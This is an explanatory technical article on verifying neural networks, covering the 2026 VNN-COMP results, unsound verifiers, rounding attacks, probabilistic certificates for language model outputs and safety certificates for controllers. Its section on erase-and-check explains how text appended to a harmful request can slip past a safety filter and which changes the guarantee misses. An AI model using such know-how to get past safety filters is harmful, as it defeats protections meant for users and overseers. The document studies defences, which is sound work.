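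Longer time limits require more computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict. Kaulen argues that better training for provable robustness has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees within a reasonable budget.

### "Safe" from sampled outputs

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das that also entered the 2026 competition, sometimes reports "safe" without covering every input. It treats the network as a black box and runs it on sample points that a Sobol sequence spreads evenly over the allowed inputs. If none is a counterexample, it picks the regions with the most extreme outputs and uses optimisation to push those outputs further. It then takes the lowest and highest values it found as the network's output range, and reports "safe" if no value in that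 range breaks the property.

The true range can be wider. Lowering the constant in the two-neuron network's margin from 0.6 to 0.45 makes the margin negative everywhere between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, with a value of −0.05 at x = 0.5. Six evenly spaced samples, at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, give margins between 0.05 and 0.45, so the network looks safe. An optimiser that started at 0.6 would probably reach 0.5 and find the error here, but in a network with thousands of inputs, a region of negative margin may have no sample near it.

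Bound propagation can produce a range that is too wide, in which case the verifier fails to prove something true and reports "unknown". A sampled range can only be too narrow, and then the tool reports "safe" when it shouldn't. Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

The competition accepted 204 "safe" verdicts from SobolBox and awarded 10 points for each, the same as for a proof. Most were certainly right, because α,β-CROWN proved the property in all 195 cases outside one image-generation benchmark. On that benchmark, SobolBox answered all 21 instances and lost points on two, which left it with a negative score.

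This record is respectable, but 194 of the 195 confirmed verdicts concern networks with two to five inputs, where samples can cover the allowed region fairly densely. It is little evidence of how well SobolBox would work on photographs with 3,072 inputs. SobolBox also has a mode for inputs that can only be 0 or 1, which never reports "safe" because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere, and that objection applies to its main mode too.

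Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees, which the next section covers. The results table lists the "verified" counts for all these tools in a single column.

### Rounding as a limit on precision

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round the rest away. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. If that result were a margin, a program using the first order would find a counterexample, and a program using the second would find the network robust.

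Rounding can make a "verified robust" verdict wrong in two ways. First, the verifier's own rounding may make its lower bound on the margin slightly too high, so that a margin that really reaches −0.000001 appears to stay above zero. A verifier can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Second, even if the verifier makes no errors, its proof usually applies to an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step.

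Researchers have deliberately produced wrong verdicts this way. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a complete verifier declared robust even though the network, when run, classified some nearby images differently. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with weights chosen so that a verifier's rounding errors would hide wrong answers. Because these were attacks, we can't use them to estimate how often rounding makes an ordinary verdict wrong, but they matter to anyone who receives both a network and its certificate from a stranger.

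Tools differ in how far they deal with rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is one of the few whose developers mention it. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they describe PyRAT as sound for floating-point arithmetic. A year later they limit the claim to ordinary processors, but PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a graphics processor, so anyone relying on the claim would need to know which processor did the calculation.

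Under the competition's 2026 rule on near-miss counterexamples, described in the first section, one tool can still report "safe" and another "unsafe" for the same instance, and both can score 10. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

The organisers determine the network's output by running it with fixed software versions on the processor of the machine that the tool's developers chose, which makes the decision repeatable. But the reference output contains rounding errors, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could change category in a different environment. For such an input, no one can say whether the network is robust without specifying the software and hardware that will run it.

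### Wrong answers and planted counterexamples

The table of incorrect answers in the 2026 results counts both false proofs of safety and claims of "unsafe" that came with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate has 955 incorrect answers, the next tool has 94, and the winner has one. A last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote out, and the competition accepted none of them. The winner's one error was probably also an "unsafe" claim with a missing or invalid counterexample, since no tool found a valid counterexample for that instance and so nothing could have contradicted an answer of "safe".

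The table also leaves out any false "safe" result that no other tool refutes. This omission matters in a 2026 benchmark of 200 robustness properties of vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. Its proposers had removed almost every instance for which an attack could find a counterexample, along with those that were easy to prove. α,β-CROWN proved 123 within the 100-second limit. A tool called ACT reported "safe" for all 200, often in about one second, and took first place.

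ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. We can't tell which from the results, because no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, and the benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. In 2023 another verifier, Marabou, reported "safe" for every vision transformer instance it was given, and α,β-CROWN's developers later helped to show that those results were unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been counterexamples.

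Zhou and colleagues devised a way to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points near the edge of the allowed region and correct answers around those points. During training they repeatedly attacked the networks and taught them to resist, so that only the planted errors would survive. They then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample these attacks found. This left 206 properties that are certainly false but that ordinary attacks fail to disprove.

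They gave these properties to four verifiers, with 100 seconds for each. Three of the verifiers reported "safe" for some of them:

| Verifier | Type of network | Planted counterexamples | False "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
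| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh neurons | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

The first four rows have a single cause. An average-pooling layer moves a small window across an image and outputs the average at each position. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculated their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In the test networks it didn't, and the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its wrong results come from its connection to Gurobi, but nobody has confirmed this, and none of these errors is evidence about rounding.

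The shared library also weakens the competition's main safeguard, which is comparing tools with each other. Two verifiers from different universities gave the same false verdicts because they relied on the same code. Agreement between tools is much better evidence when they calculate their bounds independently.

No verifier returned a false verdict on the other types of network, but this is weaker evidence of soundness than it may seem, because the verifiers ran out of time on many of these properties. This kind of test can expose an unsound step only if the verifier reaches a verdict.

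The 2026 competition included 60 new properties in the same style. This time the counterexamples were easier for the best tools to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 and proved 14 other properties. NeuralSAT lost points on eight properties for which other tools had valid counterexamples, but the results don't show whether it reported "safe" or submitted counterexamples that failed the check.

ACT contains a test that takes less work and needs no planted errors. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value falls inside the range the verifier calculated. In the two-neuron example, the first set of bounds put the margin between −0.4 and 1.6, so a sample with a margin of 1.7 would have proved the bounds wrong. The bounds could still be wrong even if every sample stays inside the range.

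### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can show that a verifier has a bug, but a user wants to know whether one particular "safe" is right. A verifier can support its verdict with a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. For the original two-neuron network, the proof needs three lines:

```
a off:        a = 0 and b >= 0,    so margin >= 0.6
a on, b off:  x <= 0.5,            so margin = 0.6 - x >= 0.1
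a on, b on:   x >= 0.5,            so margin = x - 0.4 >= 0.1
```

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic in each line is correct. It can use exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result. If a faulty library supplied a wrong bound, the corresponding line would fail the check.

Verifiers that produce such proofs have existed since at least 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that each method works only with the verifier it was built for, so it can't be used to check the many tools that produce no proofs. Proof size is another obstacle, because each case the verifier settles separately makes the proof longer, and the hardest properties need the most cases.

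VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs for "safe" verdicts, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. For now, users of the competing tools have to trust the tools' code, some of which is very new. Two researchers had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026. It proved 1,947 properties in the regular track, only 35 fewer than the winner, and doesn't appear in the table of incorrect answers. With checkable proofs, it would hardly matter who or what had written the verifier, as with the hardware verifier in the first section that a language model keeps rewriting.

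A checked proof would still describe the network as a mathematical formula. Unless the proof also accounts for rounding in the software that runs the network, an image with a margin of 0.0000001 could pass the check and still be mislabeled in use.

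## What is certified when only some inputs or outputs of a model are examined?

A proof by bound propagation covers every input in a region, including inputs the verifier never runs. Such proofs are often infeasible for very large networks and for language models that write long texts. Some methods instead run the model on random samples, while others follow only its most likely outputs or allow only certain changes to its input. These methods can still give valid guarantees, but the guarantees are more limited.

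### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them, and answers with the most common class. The noise is Gaussian, so each number in the input shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee for this method in 2019.

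Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an input x gets the winning class. If p is above one half, the vote gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2 when p is 0.977.

Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. This boundary is initially σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy is assigned to the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The winning class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Any other arrangement of wrong answers allows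 at least as large a move before the majority is lost.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from n noisy copies and accepts a small chance α that the bound is too high. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce n agreeing copies with a probability below α. The number of copies therefore caps the radius, however robust the classifier is. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the caps are:

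| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas ε in the previous section limited the change in each number separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.91 around a CIFAR-10 photograph includes every image whose 3,072 values each differ from the photograph's by at most about 8.8/255.

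The cap matters mainly for inputs on which the classifier is very consistent. If only 99% of noisy copies get the winning class, even unlimited sampling gives a radius of no more than 1.16. But if many images certified with 1,000 copies each have a radius of exactly 1.23, those images may well be more robust than that. A small sample makes the method understate the radius, which is a problem only when comparing classifiers tested with different numbers of copies.

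The chance of error applies to each certificate. Among 10,000 images certified at α = 0.001, up to ten certificates, on average, could be based on a value of p that was too high, and nobody would know which ones.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier. Even if all 100,000 sampled copies agree, the classifier might still give the wrong answer on 7 in 100,000 noisy copies, and one of those could lie much closer to x than 1.91. Keeping the guarantee in use therefore requires deploying the vote, which means running the classifier many times for each input. Smoothing has since spread to language models. *CertMoE* (2026), for example, applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks.

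### Conformal guarantees

Some VNN-COMP verifiers use conformal methods for large networks. These also rely on random samples, but their probability has a different meaning.

Suppose a tool has guessed a range for a network's output, perhaps from earlier runs. It draws 999 new inputs at random from the allowed region and records how far each output falls outside the guessed range, counting 0 for outputs inside it. It then widens the range by the largest distance. If someone draws one more input in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the probability that the last input's output falls outside the widened range is at most 1 in 1,000.

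The 99.9% figure describes the whole procedure, including the random draw of the 999 inputs, so the range from a particular draw may cover less. The chance that it covers at least 99% of the allowed inputs is 99.996%, but the guaranteed chance that it covers at least 99.9% of them is only about 63%.

Local robustness, by contrast, is a claim about every allowed input. A classifier might err only when ten particular numbers in the photograph all lie in the top tenth of their allowed ranges. If the tool samples the region uniformly, it will draw such an input once in ten billion draws on average. Its 999 samples will almost certainly miss the error, and the conformal guarantee will still be correct. But an attacker could find the error by following the slope of the margin instead of sampling at random. A conformal "safe" result is therefore useful if the inputs in service come from the distribution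 that the tool sampled, but it gives little protection against someone who chooses inputs deliberately.

What a probabilistic certificate means also depends on the quantity it bounds. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk that a language model produces unsafe text under given settings. It uses a second model, called a guardrail, to rate each text, and defines the text's risk as one minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". A harmful text that the guardrail rates as almost certainly safe therefore adds almost nothing to the bound.

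### Following only the likely tokens

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

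Most of those texts are extremely unlikely, so a verifier can save a lot of work by following only the most likely tokens. But the loss compounds, so a verifier that keeps 90% of the probability at every step has about 35% (0.9¹⁰) left after ten tokens and 3.4% after 32. To keep 90% over 32 tokens, it would have to keep 99.67% at each step.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool of this kind, LLMCHECKER. At each step, the tool takes the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has taken k tokens, and it stops at a maximum length L. It sends the remaining probability to an end state. A standard model checker then calculates the probability that the text meets a condition, such as containing more male than female terms.

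Gross and colleagues had some reason to expect that a few tokens would be enough, because the Gemma models' three most likely next tokens carried more than 90% of the probability on average across 153 prompts. Their results for whole texts depend much more on the limits. The last column below is α^L, the minimum share of probability the search keeps when only α limits it. The actual share can be larger, because the last token added often takes the total well above α, or smaller, if the cap k stops the selection early.

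| Opening words and condition | Model | α | k | L | Reported probability | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because", male terms | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 3.65% | 33% |
| "The player won because", female terms | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.30% | 33% |
| First words of *Lolita*, close copy of the novel | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 33% | 59% |
| "The exam was", positive tone | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 10% | 66% |
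| "Our story", easy to read throughout | Gemma-2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 1.58% | 0.6% |

Gemma-7B continues *Lolita* closely at least 33% of the time. This finding is solid because the texts that the search dropped can only raise that figure. The comparison between male and female terms is weaker. The search found male terms twelve times as often as female terms, but the texts it dropped may account for two-thirds of the probability or more, and the result doesn't show what they contain.

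Three further runs show that the missing part matters. They estimate the probability that Gemma-2B uses male terms within two tokens after "The player won because". With α at 0.9 and a cap of 32,000 tokens, the result is 0.5%. With a cap of nine tokens, it is 0.4%. A text that meets the condition within two tokens also meets it within five, so the five-token probability must be at least as high. Yet the main run for five tokens, with α at 0.8 and a cap of 15, reported only 0.2%. If the runs counted terms in the same way, the tighter limits left out more than half of the probability that the search was meant to find.

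The paper calls its results exact, which is correct for the restricted process. It also treats a probability of zero as verification that the model shows no bias within that process. But according to the paper, BERT and Gemma-7B scored zero for both male and female terms only because neither produced useful output for that opening.

### Counting the discarded probability

A verifier can bound the effect of the texts it dropped by adding up their probability, without knowing what they contain. If the kept texts have a total probability of 35% and none of them breaks a rule, the model breaks the rule with a probability between 0 and 65%. This bound is loose, but readers can see from it how much probability was left unchecked.

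A year after LLMCHECKER, the same three researchers added this step. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, drop any token with a probability below 0.5%, any text whose probability falls below 1 in 10,000, and any text still unfinished after 20 tokens. They prove that, for a requirement φ on finished texts,

P_kept(φ) ≤ P_model(φ) ≤ P_kept(φ) + P(dropped as unlikely) + P(cut off at the length limit).

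The lower bound holds because every kept text is one the model can produce, counted at its actual probability. The upper bound assumes that every dropped text would have satisfied φ.

One test of this uses a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model reads six features of the part and writes a sequence of operations, which should begin with one that gives the part its basic shape and end with any surface finishing. There are 7,840 possible parts, and eight versions of the model were trained on between 1% and 70% of them.

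The version trained on 15% gets every plan in its test set right when it always picks the likeliest token. When it picks tokens at random, the search follows only 90.7% of its probability on average. None of the plans the search keeps has its operations in the wrong order, so the probability of a wrong order is between 0 and 9.3% on average. Spieker and colleagues warn that finding no violations in the search does not certify that there are none.

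They also count the parts for which the model produces a correctly ordered plan with a probability of at least 90%. The certified share is 57.6% for the 15% version and 97.1% for the 30% version. The search found no wrongly ordered plan for either version. Every part that missed the 90% mark did so because of dropped probability, so the true share could be 100% for both, and the gap between the two figures may not reflect a better model. As with timeouts and certified accuracy, the certified share depends partly on the search.

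A finer search still misses most of the probability that a coarser one drops. For 200 inputs to the best-trained version, lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the dropped probability only from 2.5% to 1.9%. The rest is spread over a great many texts that are each very unlikely. Five rounds of returning to the dropped branches with the most probability reduced the median dropped share from 2.7% to 2.1% for the best-trained version, and from 92.9% to 91.9% for the version trained on 1% of the parts.

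The paper's second model writes chemical formulas. For 110 of 200 prompts, the search found no chemically valid molecule, and the paper concludes that none "is ever produced". Its theorem supports only the claim that none of the kept texts was a valid molecule.

### BEAVER

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a verifier that applies the same accounting to much larger language models. It needs a prompt, access to the model's token probabilities, and an automatic check that labels each finished response as acceptable or not. At every step it picks the unresolved text with the highest probability. If the text is finished, BEAVER runs the check on it. If not, it runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A made-up example shows the tree after three runs of the model:

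```
A (0.70)  ends here   0.56   acceptable
          continues   0.14   unresolved
B (0.20)  ends here   0.18   not acceptable
          continues   0.02   unresolved
C (0.10)              0.10   unresolved
```

The probability of an acceptable response is at least 0.56. It is at most 0.82, since an unacceptable response already accounts for 0.18. BEAVER can stop at any time and the interval will be valid. To save memory, it drops unlikely tokens and limits the number of unresolved texts it keeps, but it counts the probability of everything it drops in the upper bound.

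Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the probability of an acceptable response is below 90%, "safe" if it is at least 90%, and "open" if the interval includes values on both sides. A "safe" prompt may therefore still produce an unacceptable response one time in ten. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each. The results for toxic text were:

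| Model | Risky | Safe | Open | Average bounds on the acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 68.4–90.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 56.6–78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 0.4–39.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 3.1–31.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 2.2–23.7% |

The prompts combine provocative openings with system prompts written to bring out bad behaviour, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

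In this test, BEAVER stopped at a tolerance of 0.001 or after 2,500 runs of the model. The tolerance can mislead readers because it limits the probability of each unresolved text, not their total. A thousand unresolved texts with a probability of 0.0005 each leave half of the probability unresolved. The average intervals in the table are 21 to 39 percentage points wide. Keeping 99% of the probability at each step, as BEAVER does, can by itself leave more than a quarter unresolved after 32 tokens.

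### Is exhaustive search better than sampling?

Across the five models, BEAVER certified a risk of toxic text for 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer than a quarter of the runs. This advantage depends on how the sampling verifier works, which is to draw whole responses and credit each different one with only its own probability. If a model gives a toxic reply 70% of the time but almost never the same one twice, each reply may have a probability of a billionth, and the sampling verifier makes hardly any progress. BEAVER can often classify all responses that share an opening at once, because a response counts as toxic as soon as its opening does.

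One could easily assess such a model with ordinary statistics. Generating twenty 32-token responses takes 640 runs of the model, one per token, which is close to BEAVER's average of 595 for Gemma-3-12B. If 14 of the 20 were toxic, one could rule out a true rate of 10% or less, because a model with such a rate would produce 14 or more toxic responses in at most about two of every ten billion samples of 20.

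Sampling can also do better at showing that a rate is low. 2,500 runs are enough to draw 78 full-length responses. If none is toxic, the formula from randomized smoothing gives an upper bound of 8.5% on the toxic share, with a 0.1% chance of error. BEAVER's average interval was wider than 8.5 percentage points for all five models. But its bounds have no chance of error, and anyone with the same model and settings can reproduce them. They are therefore better suited to a certificate that has to hold up in a dispute, though sampling may often answer the practical question sooner.

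Wadhwa and colleagues use sampling to go beyond single prompts. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, so they can say with 95% confidence that at least 14% of that collection is risky for Qwen3-4B on toxic text. For leaked addresses, the figure is at least 42% for every model. They count open prompts as not risky, which is correct for a lower bound, whereas an upper bound would have to count them as risky. In the Qwen3-4B sample, the share of risky prompts is between 18% and 53%.

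Another experiment tested whether examining a model's written reasoning is enough. Two reasoning models drafted code in their reasoning and then gave an answer. Among the drafts that passed the security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky, so checking only the reasoning would have missed them.

### What the intervals leave out

BEAVER's interval accounts for dropped tokens but not for its limit on length. It treats a response as complete after 32 tokens, or 16 for email addresses, so it counts code as acceptable if the insecure line would come at token 40. Spieker and colleagues count texts that reach their length limit as unresolved, which widens the interval but keeps it valid for texts of any length. The three tools compare as follows:

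| | Gross and colleagues | Spieker and colleagues | Wadhwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT and models with up to 7 billion parameters | a small planner and an 87-million-parameter chemistry model | five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters |
| Maximum length | 2 to 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 16 or 32 tokens |
| Probability of dropped tokens | left out of the result | added to the upper bound | added to the upper bound |
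| Texts at the maximum length | judged as they stand | added to the upper bound | judged as they stand |

Even the longest of these is about a sentence or two, while current models routinely write thousands of tokens. The computation required grows with the number of likely openings, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that it explodes for longer responses.

The results also hold only for one way of picking tokens. BEAVER uses the model's unaltered probabilities, a "temperature" of 1. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely. When Spieker and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.3 for the planners trained on 30% and 70% of the parts, the certified share dropped sharply. They attribute this to probability moving below the search's threshold, so here too the drop doesn't show that the plans got worse.

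### Limits on added text

A verifier can also limit which changes to the input it considers. Someone may add text to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first defence with a provable guarantee against this. It removes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

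Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens, someone appends 20 more, and d is 20. The shortened versions have 31, 30, and so on down to 12 tokens, and the last one is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check must also flag the longer prompt, whatever the added text is. If someone appends 21 tokens, every version contains at least one of them and the guarantee no longer applies, although the filter may still flag the prompt.

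The maximum number of added tokens, d, has to stay small if they can be anywhere in the prompt. If they can only be at the end, the filter runs d + 1 times. If they can be scattered through a 30-token prompt, the filter has to check 4,526 versions for d = 3 and over a billion for d = 20. Kumar and colleagues also offer a faster variant that checks a random selection of the versions. In their tests, it flagged more than 90% of altered harmful prompts while checking 30% of the versions, but it does not provide the guarantee.

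With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on a standard set of harmful prompts. The rate is the same for every d because it is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter flags. It was estimated from 60,000 random draws and is accurate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. A larger d increases the running time and the number of chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. At d = 20, the procedure labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly in tests, but this rate is not guaranteed. A smaller filter reached 100% on the harmful prompts, but its training data came from the same collection, so that figure may not hold for other kinds of request.

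Besides the length limit, the guarantee requires that the harmful request remains word for word after the right tokens are removed, so it doesn't cover a rewritten request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested this condition and found that the defence's failures fell outside the guarantee, in cases where no shortened version was a harmful prompt that the filter could recognise.

According to Wadhwa and colleagues, later methods instead cover changes to tokens or to a model's internal numbers, conversations with several turns, and an agent's choice of tools, and most of their guarantees are statistical. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Its guarantee covers every change that shifts each of those numbers by at most δ. The detector is built so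 that its score depends linearly on each embedding, so the range of possible scores can be calculated exactly, without sampling.

It is harder to tell which changes to the text δ covers. The guarantee covers replacing a word with a synonym only if each number in the synonym's embedding is within δ of the matching number in the original word's, which someone has to measure. Inserting a word moves all the later tokens along by one place, so the guarantee will rarely cover it even when the meaning stays the same. Erase-and-check, by contrast, covers insertions up to a set length but no replacements.

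Some methods examine only some inputs and some outputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when its embeddings change slightly. Calculating how all 50,257 token scores respond would take too long, so the method bounds only a limited number of them. Those bounds alone can't rule out that one of the other tokens becomes the most likely, so a guarantee for the whole vocabulary also needs an argument about the tokens left out.

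## How far do guarantees for neural controllers and AI agents extend?

Unlike an image classifier, a controller affects its own next input, by moving a vehicle or changing a file, so a guarantee about its behavior has to cover a sequence of outputs. VNN-COMP's properties for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks cover only single pieces of advice, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move after each piece of advice and on what the networks advise for the rest of the encounter.

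The horizon of such a guarantee is the number of steps or length of time it covers. The guarantee may also cover only some of the system's possible states, if the verifier did not examine the others.

### From k steps to unlimited time

A verifier can unroll a controller much as CBMC unrolls a loop. It makes one copy of the network for each step and links the copies with a model of how the system moves. Unrolling a 300-neuron network for ten steps produces 3,000 neurons, and the resulting proof covers only those ten steps.

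whiRL, a tool for controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), started with bounded checks of this kind. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents version 2.0, which can also attempt a proof by k-induction or search for an invariant. The search is only partly automatic. The user sets its parameters, and the tool returns a range of values for which the invariant holds, if it finds one.

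Other tools compute the set of states the system could reach at each step and check that it contains no bad state. These sets are usually approximations, which can limit how many steps the tool can verify even when the controller is harmless. Suppose the state is a point (x, y) that rotates 45 degrees around the origin at each step. It starts in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, and any state with x ≥ 10 is bad. The point never gets farther than 1.42 from the origin, so the system is safe forever.

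A tool that can only store upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a box 1.41 times as wide as the original. At the next step it rotates this larger box and draws another one around it. The box reaches x = 8 after six steps and x = 11.3 after seven. The tool can therefore prove the system safe for six steps but has to return "unknown" for seven, solely because of the shape of its boxes.

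If the tool can also use edges that slope at 45 degrees, it stores the tilted square exactly, and the next turn brings back the original square. Later turns only repeat these two squares, so together they contain every run of any length.

Template polyhedra are shapes with a fixed choice of edge directions. Boxes and octagons are special cases, as *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Edoardo Bacci and colleagues used template polyhedra in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021). According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), this was the first technique for verifying that a neural controller keeps a system in a safe region for unlimited time.

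Some later work tries to lengthen the finite horizon instead. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) uses α,β-CROWN's bounds during training to make the controller easier to verify. It also trains several controllers and picks one based on the starting state, which extends the verified horizon considerably when there are many possible starting states.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

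For unlimited time, many researchers now look for a function that gives every state a number. A barrier certificate is such a function with three properties:

- Every starting state has a value of 0 or less.
- Every unsafe state has a value above 0.
- No step leads from a value of 0 or less to a value above 0.

Together these make "the value is 0 or less" an inductive invariant, so no run reaches an unsafe state. For the repaired counter, which goes from 7 back to 0, n − 7 is a barrier certificate.

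A Lyapunov certificate covers a different requirement, which is that the system settles at a target, as when a drone comes to hover at a fixed point. It assigns 0 to the target and a positive value to every other state, and the value falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl.

In recent work, the certificate is often itself a neural network. Typically, one program trains it while a verifier looks for states that break the certificate's conditions, and these states are added to the training data. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) note that this loop ends either with a verified certificate or at a limit such as a timeout. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification. Their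 training error covers whole sets of states, so an error of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained and verified certificates for nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to steering a robot dog around an obstacle. The final proofs took between half a second and about five minutes. An earlier, unverified network for the robot dog had rated a starting state as safe, but the robot violated its safety constraint after starting there.

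The certified region can be much smaller than the full set of safe states. It contained 96% of the safe states for the pendulum but only 40% for the robot arm. Yang and colleagues also warn that training can shrink the region until it disappears. A function that is positive everywhere passes their checks because it marks no state as safe, which leaves no state that could violate them. Anyone relying on such a certificate should therefore ask how large the region is and whether the system starts inside it.

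The percentages also depend on a search limit. To decide which states are safe, Yang and colleagues simulated 100 steps from each sampled state and counted the state as safe if no failure occurred. A state that first fails at step 101 would therefore count as safe. This affects only the estimate of how much the certificate covers, since the proof doesn't use the simulations.

### Leaving the box

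The certificates from these tasks became the cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP, which had 12 instances in 2026. Its proposers, in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, say that the properties must hold everywhere in the state space. In practice the specification gives a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state, so "everywhere" means everywhere in a box. If V is the certificate, the verifier checks two conditions for every state x in the box:

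V(x) ≤ 0 → x meets the safety constraint,

V(x) ≤ 0 → V(next state) ≤ 0.

Neither condition requires the next state to lie in the box, so both can hold for a system that fails. The broken counter, for example, adds 1 at every tick and fails at 12. If the box runs from 0 to 10 and V is −1 for every n, the first condition holds because no state in the box is bad. The second holds because V is −1 after every step, including the one from 10 to 11. But 11 is outside the box, so the step from 11 to 12 goes unchecked, as it did under TLC's constraint n ≤ 10.

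A third condition closes the gap by requiring the next state to be in the box whenever V(x) ≤ 0. The broken counter fails this condition at n = 10. The repaired counter passes with V = n − 7, because a step from any state between 0 and 7 stays in that range.

Yang and colleagues treat the box as the complete state space, which would mean that no system could leave it, but a physical system may. In their lane-keeping task, the safety constraint limits the car's sideways position and heading, but only the box limits its sideways speed and rate of turn. In the tasks with obstacles, the state includes the obstacle's position relative to the vehicle, so a vehicle that keeps driving away from the obstacle will eventually leave any finite box. It is probably safe then, but if it turns around, it could re-enter the box at a speed for which V is above 0, where the certificate gives no guarantee.

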